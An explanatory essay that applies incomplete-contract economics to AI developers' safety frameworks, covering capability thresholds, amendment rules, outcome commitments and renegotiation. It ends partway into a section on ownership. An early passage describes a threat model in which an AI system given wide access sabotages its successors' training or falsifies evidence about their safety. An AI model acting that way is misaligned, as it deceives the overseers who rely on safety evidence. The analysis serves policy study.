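# Unforeseen dangers and fixed AI safety commitments: what incomplete-contract theory says

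## Why written safety commitments leave gaps

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September of that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks. By December 2025, twelve developers had published one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

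The writers of a safety commitment can provide only for dangers they have thought of. Google DeepMind says it derives its thresholds from "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. Economists have debated since the 1980s how much damage the same problem does in contracts between firms. Much of that debate applies to AI safety, though safety frameworks differ from contracts in important ways.

### What a safety framework contains

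Most frameworks have four parts. The first is a set of threat models, each describing how an AI model could lead to a particular severe harm. One threat model in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns sabotage. A company might rely heavily on an AI system and give it wide access to sensitive assets. The system could then tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence about their safety, making a later catastrophe more likely. METR found that the three most common threat models across the industry are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

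Capability thresholds, which are described levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards, turn these accounts into something a developer can test for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI still applies this threshold and announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that Astra was its first model to meet it.

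Required safeguards are the measures a developer must have in place once a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI requires them before release at the High level, and already during development at the Critical level. It had not worked out the Critical safeguards when it wrote the framework, so the framework contains an instruction to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified them. Such an instruction is a fallback, an action that applies if nothing else is agreed or shown.

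Amendment rules determine who may change the text. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of the differences. The policy has gone through nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December. METR found provisions for updates in all twelve frameworks it surveyed, capability thresholds in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

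Developers' lists of dangers differ. OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattacks, while Anthropic's current table of thresholds has no row for them. Google DeepMind covers harmful manipulation, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. That choice was deliberate, so not all of the differences come from a failure of foresight. Still, specialists who study much the same technology at the same time have not agreed on one list, which is some reason to doubt that any of the lists is complete.

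### Three reasons for an incomplete contract

Economists call an agreement with this defect an incomplete contract. In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, Eric Maskin (2002) calls a contract incomplete if it depends less on later events than its parties would like. Suppose two firms agree to trade a component that one of them has yet to design. The right price depends on what the component turns out to be, so a contract that fixes a single price regardless is incomplete. Tirole (1999) remarked in *Incomplete Contracts* that almost every real contract looks incomplete to an economist.

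Maskin gives three reasons why parties end up with incomplete contracts. The parties may know some facts that the court, or whoever else enforces the contract, cannot verify. Some events are impossible to foresee or describe in advance. The parties foresee other events but leave them out because writing them all down would cost too much.

The three reasons produce different gaps, which an invented framework clause can bring out:

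> Before releasing a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, the developer will put in place safeguards that block such help.

Suppose the developer releases a model without the safeguards, and a critic objects that the model does give substantial help. The developer designed the tests, chose the novices who took part, and knows how hard its staff tried to draw out the ability, while the critic has only a published summary. The clause covers the case exactly, but nobody outside the company can show that the developer has broken it. Sometimes the developer can hardly judge any better. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

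A different gap opens if the people who wrote the clause pictured a person typing questions to a chatbot, but the danger arises another way. For example, an AI agent running an automated laboratory for a drug company could produce a dangerous pathogen during an ordinary optimisation task, with no novice involved and nobody seeking a weapon. The developer would have kept its commitment by running every test it promised, and better tests for the listed danger would have made no difference.

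Tirole points out that people can foresee a contingency without being able to describe it in advance. A firm that commissions research cannot describe the invention it hopes to buy, but it knows that an invention may come and roughly what one would be worth. Similarly, a developer might be unable to describe the next route to mass casualties but still know that it has to prevent mass casualties. Or it might be in the worse position of unawareness, where no one has thought of the possibility. A remedy that helps when a danger is foreseen but cannot be described may be useless when no one is aware of it.

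Safety commitments also have gaps because spelling out every case would take too much work. Suppose the drafters realise that what counts as "substantial" help varies with the pathogen, the user's training and the tools connected to the model. They could set a separate threshold for every combination, but twenty pathogens, five levels of training and ten sets of tools would make a thousand entries, many of them soon out of date. So they write "substantial" and knowingly leave the decision to whoever later has to apply the clause, perhaps with a product launch waiting.

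Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how quickly the work of careful drafting adds up. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI abilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and in April the company chose the first meaning. In July it revised the threshold again to clarify that a model would not cross it if AI merely made up for a slowdown elsewhere and progress held steady. Anthropic conceded in its record of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Some of that difficulty comes from the effort of drafting and some from readings the company had not anticipated, so a gap in a real commitment can have more than one of the textbook causes.

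Maskin does not give the three reasons equal weight. He sets aside the cost of writing because economists have no accepted way to measure it. He argues that, under certain conditions, indescribable events do not harm the parties, provided that they can assign probabilities to their payoffs. A payoff is what an outcome is worth to a party, whatever physical events produced it. He still considers unverifiable facts a real obstacle. If he is right, people concerned about safety frameworks should worry less about unlisted dangers and more about whether anyone can check the promises.

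### The hold-up problem

Gaps in a contract can do damage before anything unforeseen happens. Suppose a supplier can make an investment that costs 6 and adds 10 to the joint surplus, the total gain it shares with its customer. The investment is worth making because it produces a net gain of 4. But the contract could not describe the result in advance, so the two will bargain over the 10 after the supplier has spent the 6. If the supplier expects to get half, it expects to spend 6 and receive 5, so it does not invest. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

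Promising the supplier a better price is of limited help if the two sides can renegotiate, that is, change the contract by mutual consent after events have unfolded. In an example from Tirole, a research unit tries to produce an invention for a user. Suppose the invention is worth 10 to the user, who promises to pay 8 for it. When it arrives, the user can reject it as worthless, and the contract contains no description that would prove otherwise. Both sides still gain from a trade, so they agree on a new price of 5, which splits the value equally. The promise of 8 was therefore never worth more than 5 to the research unit. It would have held if the two could have bound themselves not to renegotiate, because the user would then have had to pay 8 or go without something worth 10.

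Safety work can run into the same problem. An outside testing group might consider spending 6 on tools that work only with one developer's models. Once the tools exist, the developer can offer just 5, because the group can't sell them to anyone else. A group that expects this won't build the tools, and the developer will be less prepared for a surprise than both would have liked.

### How a framework differs from a contract

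Changing a contract requires the other side's consent, but a developer can amend its own safety framework without outside approval. At OpenAI, the whole process takes place within the company. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a designee decides, and the board may reverse the decision.

Revisions can change a policy's central promise. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Since February 2026 the company has separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on its own. It argues that pausing alone might let the least careful developers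 set the pace. It still promises to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that it leads its competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though readers could easily take it for a case of "binding ourselves to the mast".

The same freedom lets a developer close a gap quickly, because no counterparty can hold out for better terms. In August 2026, after a security incident and early signs of Astra's abilities, OpenAI described new monitoring and a two-week pause in part of its training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also said that it needed a broader approach than its current framework. A developer can therefore respond to a danger that its written commitments don't cover, but whether it does so is largely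 its own choice.

The people a framework protects are not parties to it. Someone who would die in an engineered pandemic has no say over where the threshold lies, cannot refuse an amendment and has nothing to bargain with. This limits how far Maskin's reassuring conclusion about indescribable events applies, because it concerns the welfare of the contracting parties, and an agreement that suits two firms perfectly can still be disastrous for their neighbours.

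These commitments are also usually not enforceable in court. Anthropic describes its policy as a "voluntary framework", and its own Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls about what the policy means. Legislation has begun to change this. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. But developers have tended to meet such duties in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice, uses a different measure of harm from the company's Preparedness Framework. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Even under the Californian law, the developer writes the framework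 it must follow. OpenAI can also update its legal framework if it publishes its reasons for material changes within 30 days.

The last difference is that the harm may exceed what the developer can pay. Contracts hold largely because breaking them is expensive, and in Maskin's example, large enough fines make both sides invest as they should. But no fine can take more than the offender owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion. If it considers only that loss, it will decline a $1 billion safeguard that would remove the risk entirely. OpenAI's definition of severe harm describes harm on this scale, and no payment compensates the dead. A promise that works by making the developer pay afterwards is therefore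 weakest against the harms that frameworks exist to prevent, which makes the developer's obligations before release especially important.

### Four answers to the problem

Governments have lived with incomplete texts for far longer than AI developers have. Tirole observes that the US Department of State works under an objective as loose as promoting the country's long-range security and well-being, and that a legislature consists of voting rights and checks, with no schedule of the decisions it is to reach. For safety frameworks, the proposals come down to four:

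- Commit to outcomes: the developer promises to keep harm or risk below a stated level whatever its source, on the reasoning behind Maskin and Tirole's "irrelevance theorem" that people who can value consequences need not describe causes.
- Settle who decides: since no text will cover everything, the important thing is to assign in advance the right to decide whatever the text leaves unsettled, which economists call the residual control right.
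- Keep fixed prohibitions with a cautious default: the developer rules out a few things absolutely and, where the text gives no answer, falls back on a safe action such as not releasing the model.
- State a purpose and let the text change: the developer binds itself to an aim and revises the detailed rules as it learns what the dangers are.

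## The case for committing to outcomes

A roofer who guarantees that a roof will not leak for ten years does not have to list the ways roofs leak. The guarantee covers leaks caused by frost, bad nails or woodpeckers, even if nobody thought of those causes when it was written. An outcome commitment works the same way because it limits harm or risk whatever the source, while a listed-danger commitment applies only to the dangers in its text.

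Maskin and Tirole made the strongest theoretical case for contracts of this kind in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999). Their irrelevance theorem shows that, under certain conditions, people who cannot describe future events in advance can do as well from a contract as people who can.

### Contracting on payoffs

The parties to a contract care about physical events only for what those events are worth to them, so they can agree on payoffs now and fill in the physical details later. Suppose two firms want to trade a component that nobody has designed. They can't yet specify, say, a titanium valve rated to 300 degrees, but they may know that the component will be worth between 80 and 120 to the buyer and cost the seller between 30 and 50 to make. They can set a price now for every combination of value and cost, and specify the component once someone has designed it.

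In the formal version, the contract refers to numbered options. Option 3 might be worth 100 to the buyer and cost the seller 40, although no one yet knows what option 3 physically is. After events unfold, a "deciphering key" matches the numbers to real actions. Maskin and Tirole draw a rough analogy with financial markets, where people can buy securities that pay out in money and decide what to buy with it once they know what has happened.

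In the simplest case, a buyer wants one unit of a good that will be worth 100 if it is the right one and nothing otherwise, but nobody can say in advance which good that will be. The contract lets the seller describe a good later. The buyer then either accepts it and pays 100, or rejects it and pays nothing. The buyer gains nothing by rejecting the right good, the seller gains nothing by offering the wrong one, and an upfront payment can divide the profit however the two sides like. As in Tirole's example of the research unit, the contract works only if the parties cannot renegotiate after a rejection.

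### A challenge with fines

Such a contract is harder to write when the value varies and only the parties know it. The price then has to depend on what they report, and each has an incentive to lie. Maskin describes a mechanism, a procedure written into the contract, that makes lying unprofitable. Maskin uses symbols, but the mechanism is easier to follow with numbers.

Suppose a seller can spend 6 on research that raises the value of a good to the buyer from 90 to 100. Making the good costs the seller 40. Both sides will know the value and the cost before they trade, but a court can verify neither. Under the contract, the buyer announces the value, the seller announces the cost, and the price is the value plus the cost minus 70. If the seller does the research and both sides are honest, the price is 70 and each side gains 30, not counting investments. The price rises by the same amount as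 the value, so the seller receives an extra 10 for spending 6 on research. This solves the hold-up problem for the seller. It also solves the problem for a buyer who could invest in reducing the production cost, because the price falls by the same amount as the cost.

The price rule gives the buyer a reason to lie, though. By announcing a value of 80, the buyer would cut the price to 50 and gain 20 at the seller's expense. The contract therefore allows the seller to challenge the announcement, as follows:

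1. The buyer pays the seller a fine of 50.
2. The seller names a price above the announced value, say 90, and the buyer chooses between trading at that price and not trading.
3. If the buyer chooses to trade, the challenge succeeds and they trade at 90.
4. If the buyer chooses not to trade, the challenge fails and the seller pays a fine of 100 to a third party.

A buyer who really valued the good at 80 would refuse to trade at 90, because the trade would lose them 10. This buyer values it at 100 and gains 10 by trading. Accepting the trade therefore shows that the buyer lied.

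| What happens | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer announces 100, no challenge | 30 | 30 |
| Buyer announces 80, no challenge | 50 | 10 |
| Buyer announces 80, seller challenges, they trade at 90 | −40 | 100 |
| Buyer announces 100, seller challenges, buyer refuses to trade at 110 | −50 | −50 |

A seller can raise its payoff from 10 to 100 by challenging a lie, but it would lose money by challenging the truth. It would have to name a price above 100, which an honest buyer would refuse, and the seller would then collect 50, pay out 100 and lose the sale. The buyer can work this out beforehand and so announces 100. A matching procedure keeps the seller honest about the cost. If everyone reasons correctly, nobody pays a fine.

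The seller's fine of 100 has to go to an outsider. If the buyer received it, a lying buyer could refuse the trade and turn a loss of 40 into a gain of 50. But then, just before the fine is paid, both sides would prefer to cancel the contract and share the 100. If the buyer could expect half of it, refusing the trade would leave a lying buyer with 0 instead of −40, and the challenge would no longer expose the lie. Segal, and Hart and Moore, built models in which renegotiation leaves such mechanisms with little or no effect. This objection matters a great deal to the case for settling who decides.

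Maskin proposes replacing the seller's fine with a gamble. If a challenge fails, a random draw with even odds decides whether the seller pays the buyer a large sum, say 1,000, or the buyer pays it to the seller. A risk-neutral buyer gains nothing from this on average, and so has no reason to make a sound challenge fail. A seller who dislikes risk will not bring a false challenge, for fear of the gamble. The draw has to follow the buyer's choice immediately, so that there is no time to call it off. Maskin imagines the buyer pressing one of two keys on a computer, one of which triggers the draw.

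Hardly anyone signs contracts like this, and Maskin and Tirole do not recommend them. They asked what rational parties could achieve, and they argue that anyone who finds the mechanisms absurd should question the assumption of perfect rationality. They also show that the parties would rarely need the full mechanism. In a shorter version, one side proposes a single action, and the other accepts it or pays a small fee to start the full mechanism. Since both know how the full mechanism would end, the first side makes a fair proposal and the other accepts it.

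The threat of such a fine works only as well as it is enforced. In *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, Scott points out that the economists' mechanisms rely on perfect and free enforcement, whereas real courts are expensive and often lack the information to judge what the parties did.

### What the theorem assumes

The parties must be able to assign probabilities to their possible payoffs, even if they don't know what events will produce them. Maskin and Tirole point out that economists who rely on indescribable events have usually assumed this already. For example, a supplier that refuses to invest 6 because it expects to get back only 5 knows enough to write a contract about payoffs. This is an effective reply to other economists, but it doesn't show that real people can make such forecasts, and Maskin concedes that this may be too much to expect.

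They also need a fallback that they can describe in advance and that will always be available. In the example, the fallback is to not trade. Both sides must prefer what the contract would give them, or the fallback would not be a threat. It must also be bearable enough that an honest party will choose it when challenged, since an honest buyer shows its honesty by refusing to trade.

The theorem also assumes that both parties learn what has happened before they have to act on it. In the general mechanism, one side lists the actions that have turned out to be possible, and the other can challenge the list by producing an action that is missing. A court must then be able to tell whether that action was possible. Maskin and Tirole suspect that the theorem would still hold if one side knew more than the other, but they do not prove it.

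The parties must either be able to bind themselves not to renegotiate or be averse to risk. Maskin and Tirole doubt that binding oneself is as hard as economists usually suppose. The parties could register their contract publicly and carry out the mechanism in front of an arbitrator. They could also include a clause letting either side collect a large penalty from the other by producing evidence of a second contract. Anyone who made a side deal would then risk being reported by the other party.

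The last condition is that the contract be welfare-neutral, meaning that it gives the parties the same payoffs in any two equivalent situations. Two situations are equivalent if, apart from their physical labels, the parties face the same options with the same consequences for each of them. The condition is needed because all the information in the mechanism comes from the parties' choices. If two situations give the parties the same reasons to choose one thing over another, they will choose the same way in both, and nobody else can tell the situations apart.

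Maskin and Tirole illustrate this with a worker who makes widgets. A worker who works hard produces a blue widget, and one who shirks produces a red one. Effort makes high quality more likely but does not guarantee it. If the parties know about the colours in advance, the contract can pay for a blue widget, and a hard-working worker runs no risk. If they don't, the contract can't make use of colour, because nobody cares about it and so no choice offered to the parties later would reveal it. The employer then has to pay for quality, and a worker who works hard but is unlucky loses out.

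The difference can be large. Suppose effort costs the worker 10 and raises the chance of high quality from 40% to 80%. A bonus of slightly more than 10 for a blue widget makes the effort worthwhile. A bonus for quality has to exceed 25, because effort raises the chance of earning it by only 40 percentage points, and a worker who makes the effort still has a 20% chance of missing it. But the parties have to specify evidence of effort in advance, while they can leave outcomes undescribed until they occur.

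Insurance can fail for a similar reason. Suppose two cautious partners know that luck will favour one of them. They will then have two possible actions, one that evens out their fortunes and one that doubles the gap. In advance, both would agree always to even things out, but they cannot write that into the contract if they cannot describe the two actions beforehand. Afterwards, the unlucky partner will want the equalising action and the lucky one will oppose it, so a rule such as "do what the first partner prefers" protects them only when the first partner is the unlucky one. People may therefore need to describe a precaution in advance because one of them will want to abandon it later.

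Almost all the economic models that Maskin and Tirole criticised satisfy welfare-neutrality, so their criticism of those models stands. But they call the assumption "by no means innocuous". It fails in ordinary models of employment, where pay depends on a measure of performance such as profit.

### Broad terms and unknown risks

The legal scholar George Triantis made a plainer version of the same argument in *Contractual Allocations of Unknown Risks* (1992). He argued that parties can allocate a risk they have never thought of by allocating a broader risk that contains it. Suppose a shipping company agrees to carry grain for a fixed price, and then a stranded ship that nobody foresaw blocks a canal and doubles the length of the voyage. The fixed price had already placed the risk of higher costs on the shipping company. To agree on that price, the parties only needed to consider how far costs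 might rise, not why they might rise.

A broad term protects people only if they can enforce it after a surprise. The law has long excused parties from promises that became impossible to keep, and American courts gradually extended the excuse to promises that had merely become impracticable. In a 1987 ruling cited by *In Defense of the Impossibility Defense*, a federal appeals court said that the growth of commerce had made the old strictness "economically and socially unworkable". Triantis criticised the looser doctrine. If a court excuses the shipping company because no one foresaw the blocked canal, it reassigns a risk that the price had already allocated. An AI developer's promise to limit harm "whatever its source" could be weakened in the same way. Unless the promise rules out the excuse, the developer can argue after an accident that nobody could have expected it to provide for something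 so strange.

### Outcome commitments for AI

Maskin and Tirole were not writing about AI, and any application of their theorem to safety frameworks is an extrapolation. The closest equivalent of a contract on payoffs would be a numerical limit on risk, as in this invented clause:

> The developer will release a model only if the chance that it contributes, by any route, to more than a thousand deaths in the following year is below one in 100,000.

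A clause about novices and biological weapons would not cover the AI agent in the drug company's laboratory, but this one does, even if its drafters had never heard of automated laboratories. It would also cover a model that gave hospitals subtly wrong doses, or one that helped someone disable a city's water supply.

The developer also has to say whose risk it is limiting. Ten developers that each keep to one in 100,000 could together impose a risk of about one in 10,000. If each counts only the risk it adds to what its rivals already impose, all ten might report almost no risk while the total rises. Anthropic used to promise to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable. It now allows itself to justify a decision partly by the risk that other companies' systems pose anyway. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit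 Trust must approve the risk report.

Someone also has to show that a model is within the limit. One way is a safety argument, in which the developer has to prove, with evidence, that the model is safe enough. Anthropic has moved towards this approach. In October 2024 it replaced a fixed set of tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from its capability thresholds, partly because predefined tests could miss emerging risks. The same revision made its required safeguards "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". By 2026 Anthropic had concluded that listing specific controls for future levels of ability was "overly rigid", and its recommendations for the industry instead call for a "strong argument" that the risk is low.

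For example, Anthropic's policy covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known biological weapons. It recommends that the developer of such a model argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model. The policy mentions measures that the developer will probably need, such as defences against theft and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's restrictions), but the developer has to show that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely.

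This is only partly an outcome commitment. The argument is about results, but the recommendation to make it applies only when a model crosses one of four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A danger outside those four would not call for an argument. The threshold for automated research comes closest to the theorem, because a developer that reaches it should rule out catastrophic harm by any user, by its own staff up to the chief executive, and by the model itself. Anthropic also includes an assessment of overall risk in the reports it publishes every three to six months, although the analysis in those reports starts from a list of threat models.

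There is a case for using vague terms such as "strong argument." Scott and Triantis (2005), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, explain that precise terms cost more to draft, while vague ones leave more of the cost to any later dispute. The parties can reduce the cost of disputes by agreeing in advance on who has to prove what, and to what standard.

Safety arguments are appealing largely because they put the burden of proof on the developer. If a framework restricts release only when a model has crossed a threshold, a developer with inconclusive test results can go ahead because no one has shown that the model crossed it, but if the developer must first make a strong argument for safety, the same results are a reason to wait. Unlike a list of tests, requiring an argument also lets a reviewer raise a danger that the framework's drafters missed, for example by asking what would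 happen if a customer connected the model to laboratory equipment.

A vague standard in a contract is tolerable because a court can eventually decide what it means, but safety frameworks usually have no such court. Anthropic acknowledges that organisations may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement. The company commissions an external review roughly once a year, but this covers whether it followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". It promises a fuller external review of its reasoning if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot block a release.

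### How far the conditions hold for AI

A risk limit assumes that someone can estimate the risk. If experts can only narrow the chance of disaster to between one in a million and one in a hundred, they cannot tell whether it is below a limit of one in 100,000. The hardest question for this approach is whether people can forecast harm without being able to name its cause, and that question needs separate treatment.

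Even with good forecasts, outsiders could still be harmed, because the theorem does not protect their payoffs. The welfare-neutrality requirement makes this worse, because two situations that differ only in what happens to outsiders are equivalent for the parties, and a mechanism that depends on the parties' choices must therefore treat both situations alike. Maskin and Tirole do not discuss such cases, but this follows from their condition.

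When a disaster would bankrupt the developer, a version of the challenge mechanism can reveal something about its probability but not its severity. Suppose again that a developer worth $50 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, and that it knows this but announces a chance of 0.1%. A regulator challenges the figure by offering to insure the developer against all liability for $200 million. If 0.1% were the developer's real estimate, it would expect to lose only $50 million without insurance and would decline. At 1% it expects to lose $500 million, so it accepts, which reveals that its real estimate is higher than the one it announced. But it would make the same choice whether the damage came to $60 billion or $6 trillion, because either would bankrupt it, so the regulator can't tell how bad the disaster would be.

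Harm to outsiders is therefore like the colour of the widget. Either the commitment has to describe it in advance, or the law has to make it matter to one of the parties, for example by making an insurer liable for the full amount. A developer that commits to outcomes has to define which harms count, but that is easier than listing every cause. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for instance, counts deaths, injuries and economic damage whatever causes them. But a definition of harm can also have gaps. A model that gradually manipulated voters might do lasting damage to a country without killing anyone or causing a measurable financial loss.

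The widget example also applies to rewarding care. Catastrophes are rare even when developers are careless, so avoiding one is very weak evidence that a developer was careful. Suppose a precaution costing $1 billion reduces the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%. If the developer pays only after a disaster, the penalty has to exceed $100 billion to make the precaution worthwhile, because the precaution reduces the chance of paying it by one percentage point. A developer worth $50 billion cannot pay that. But if the framework specifies a record that reliably shows whether the developer took the precaution, a penalty of slightly more than $1 billion for skipping it is enough.

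Such a record might show how hard staff tried to draw out a dangerous ability, or who overruled a warning and why. It could also include copies of the model from before its safety training. Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive logs of its critical AI development work for models that cross the automated-research threshold, and to have AI systems search them for problems. A rule can require logs without anyone knowing what the danger will be, but it has to be in place before the work begins, because a company that waits until after an accident to decide which records mattered may find that it never kept them. A developer that replaced all its procedural rules with a single limit on risk would lose this requirement.

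An AI developer's obvious fallback is to withhold a model from release, which is easy to describe and usually available. But this does not prevent harm that arises before release, such as sabotage by a model that the developer uses internally, and it comes too late if someone has already copied the model. Stopping the training or internal use of a model would deal with more dangers, but the developer would give up more.

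The fallback also has to be acceptable to whoever must carry it out. In Maskin's mechanism the parties never end up with the fallback, because both sides foresee everything and behave honestly. Real safety arguments will sometimes fail even when everyone is honest, and the developer then has to withhold the model. If that means losing $10 billion of business to a less careful rival, its managers will be tempted to accept a weak safety argument. They may also sincerely believe, as Anthropic argues, that pausing alone could backfire, partly because the developer would lose its ability to do safety research. If they are right, withholding the model is a poor fallback for the public as well as for the company. But the company has a stake in reaching that conclusion, and can use it as an excuse to release the model even when it is false.

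Safety frameworks fall furthest short on the condition about renegotiation. The random fine works because one of the parties would refuse to remove it, whereas a developer can raise its own risk limit, narrow the definition of harm or lower its standard for safety arguments just when the commitment starts to cost it money. Risk aversion doesn't help, since a developer that fears a penalty has more reason to delete it. Public registration, arbitration and penalties for side deals wouldn't help either unless someone else had the right to enforce the original terms. An outcome commitment can bind a developer only if someone outside the company can reject its safety argument and refuse its amendments.

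## The case for settling who decides

The theorem behind outcome commitments holds only if the parties can bind themselves to a contract or at least one of them is risk-averse. Several economists have found that when neither condition is met, a contract may be worth almost nothing, however carefully the parties draft it, and that they should focus on settling who decides whatever it leaves open. For an AI developer, that would mean arguing less over the wording of a threshold and more over who interprets it, who can change it and who can overrule the company.

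### What renegotiation does to a contract

In Tirole's example, the research unit was promised 8 for an invention worth 10 but got only 5, because the user could reject the invention and bargain again. Tirole shows that if nobody can describe the invention in advance, and the two sides split any gains from renegotiation equally, a contract can secure the research unit any share of the value up to half, but no more. If the research unit can also hide an invention until the bargaining begins, the only possible result is an even split, which the two sides would have reached without a contract.

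Ilya Segal found something similar in 1999. In his model, a buyer and a seller know that one of many goods will turn out to be the right one to trade, but they don't know which. The more goods there are, the more wrong ones each side can pass off as the right one to get a better price. As the number of goods grows, the advantage of the best possible contract over no contract shrinks toward zero.

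Hart and Moore (1998), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, built a model of this kind in answer to Maskin and Tirole. In a numerical version, a seller can make any of N widgets, but only one, the special widget, will be worth trading. It will cost the seller 10 to make if an earlier investment pays off and 20 if it fails. In either case, the costs of the other widgets are spread evenly between 10 and 20. The buyer has all the bargaining power and so takes the whole gain from any renegotiation.

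Suppose the contract lets the buyer choose a widget and pay a fixed price of 25 for it. If the two sides cannot renegotiate, the buyer chooses the special widget, because the others are useless. The seller earns 15 if the investment succeeded and 5 if it failed, so the seller keeps the full 10 that a successful investment saves.

The result changes if the two sides can renegotiate. In the case of two widgets, the other widget costs 15. If the investment succeeds, the buyer names that wrong widget. Nobody wants it, and the special widget costs only 10, so both sides can gain by switching. The buyer demands the saving of 5 as a price cut, which leaves the seller with 10, just as if it had made the wrong widget. If the investment fails, the special widget is already the most expensive, so the buyer cannot threaten to name a costlier one, and the seller earns 5 as before. The seller therefore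 gains only 5 from a successful investment, down from 10.

With a hundred widgets, the buyer can name one that costs 19.9, and the reward drops to 0.1. In general, the reward is (c2 − c1)/N, where N is the number of widgets and c1 and c2 are the low and high costs of the special widget.

A cleverer contract would not help. When the investment pays off, the hundred widgets cost 10, 10.1, 10.2 and so on up to 19.9. When it fails, they cost 10.1, 10.2 and so on up to 20. Each widget on the second list costs only 0.1 more than the widget in the same place on the first. Every widget is equally likely to hold a given place, so the two sides can make almost the same claims and threats whether or not the investment pays off. The seller's earnings in the two cases therefore can't differ by more than 0.1.

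Hart and Moore cross two questions: whether the parties can describe the goods in advance, and whether they can commit themselves not to renegotiate. In this example, the seller's reward for a successful investment comes out as follows:

| | They can describe the widgets | They cannot describe the widgets |
|---|---|---|
| They can rule out renegotiation | 10 | 10 |
| They cannot rule it out | 10/N | 10/N |

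If the parties can describe the widgets but can't stop themselves renegotiating, they might name widget number 7 in advance at a fixed price. On average, that widget costs 10/N less when the investment has paid off, so the seller gains no more than before. Being able to describe the widgets makes no difference in either row, but being able to commit not to renegotiate makes a very large difference. The two camps therefore agree that being unable to describe the future does little harm by itself. They disagree about whether people can keep themselves from rewriting what they signed.

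### Whether the parties can refuse to renegotiate

Maskin and Tirole doubt that rational people would let renegotiation undo their contracts. The buyer and seller in these models can foresee every payoff, yet they cannot write a clause that forbids renegotiation. People who set up irrevocable trusts write clauses that forbid changes. Maskin and Tirole accept that renegotiation is common in practice, but they say nobody has a theory of why rational parties would let it constrain them.

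Oliver Hart suggested that a buyer and seller who wanted to trade more than their contract allowed could get round a ban on second contracts by using a middleman, because their deals with the middleman would not count as a second contract between them. Maskin and Tirole reply that the penalty for a second contract could cover any set of outside deals with the same effect. Hart also suggested that a party facing the random fine might insure against it. Maskin and Tirole reply that the buyer and seller could keep the details of the randomising device to themselves.

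A seller who has brought a false challenge would still like to cancel the gamble, and would pay, say, up to 300 to do so. The buyer loses nothing on average if the gamble goes ahead, so the buyer can demand a good part of the 300 for agreeing to cancel. If the stakes are high enough, a false challenge costs the seller more than the seller could gain from it, whether or not the gamble takes place. A seller who foresees this won't bring one.

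The proof puts no limit on the size of the fines, although Maskin and Tirole suspect that small ones would be enough. They also concede that when parties can renegotiate, being unable to describe the future is more likely to leave them worse off, because they can no longer use the threat of a wasteful outcome to get each other to tell the truth.

In the Nobel lecture *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) admits to being uncomfortable with the assumptions used to restore the case for incomplete contracts. Segal's model and Hart's model with Moore need parties who don't mind risk, can't bring in outsiders, and can always reopen the deal after any procedure has finished. But eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published their mechanisms, Hart knew of no contract that used one. Hart thought it too easy to blame the courts, because if such contracts solved the problem, clever judges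 would have learned to enforce them. Later work also showed that the mechanisms can break down when each side is slightly unsure of what the other knows. Hart concludes that people are not fully rational, and that economists will have to give up the assumption that they are, even though this leaves no single way to build a model.

The theory gives a reason to treat the power to revise a promise as part of the promise, and to ask who holds that power, though it does not prove that detailed promises are useless.

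### Who owns the coal mine

Sanford Grossman and Hart started from that question in the summer of 1983. They wanted to know why one firm would buy another when the two could sign a contract instead. They proposed that ownership consists of the residual control right, so a firm that buys another gains the right to decide whatever a contract between them would have left out. They published the theory in 1986, and Hart and John Moore extended it in 1990 to cases with many owners and assets.

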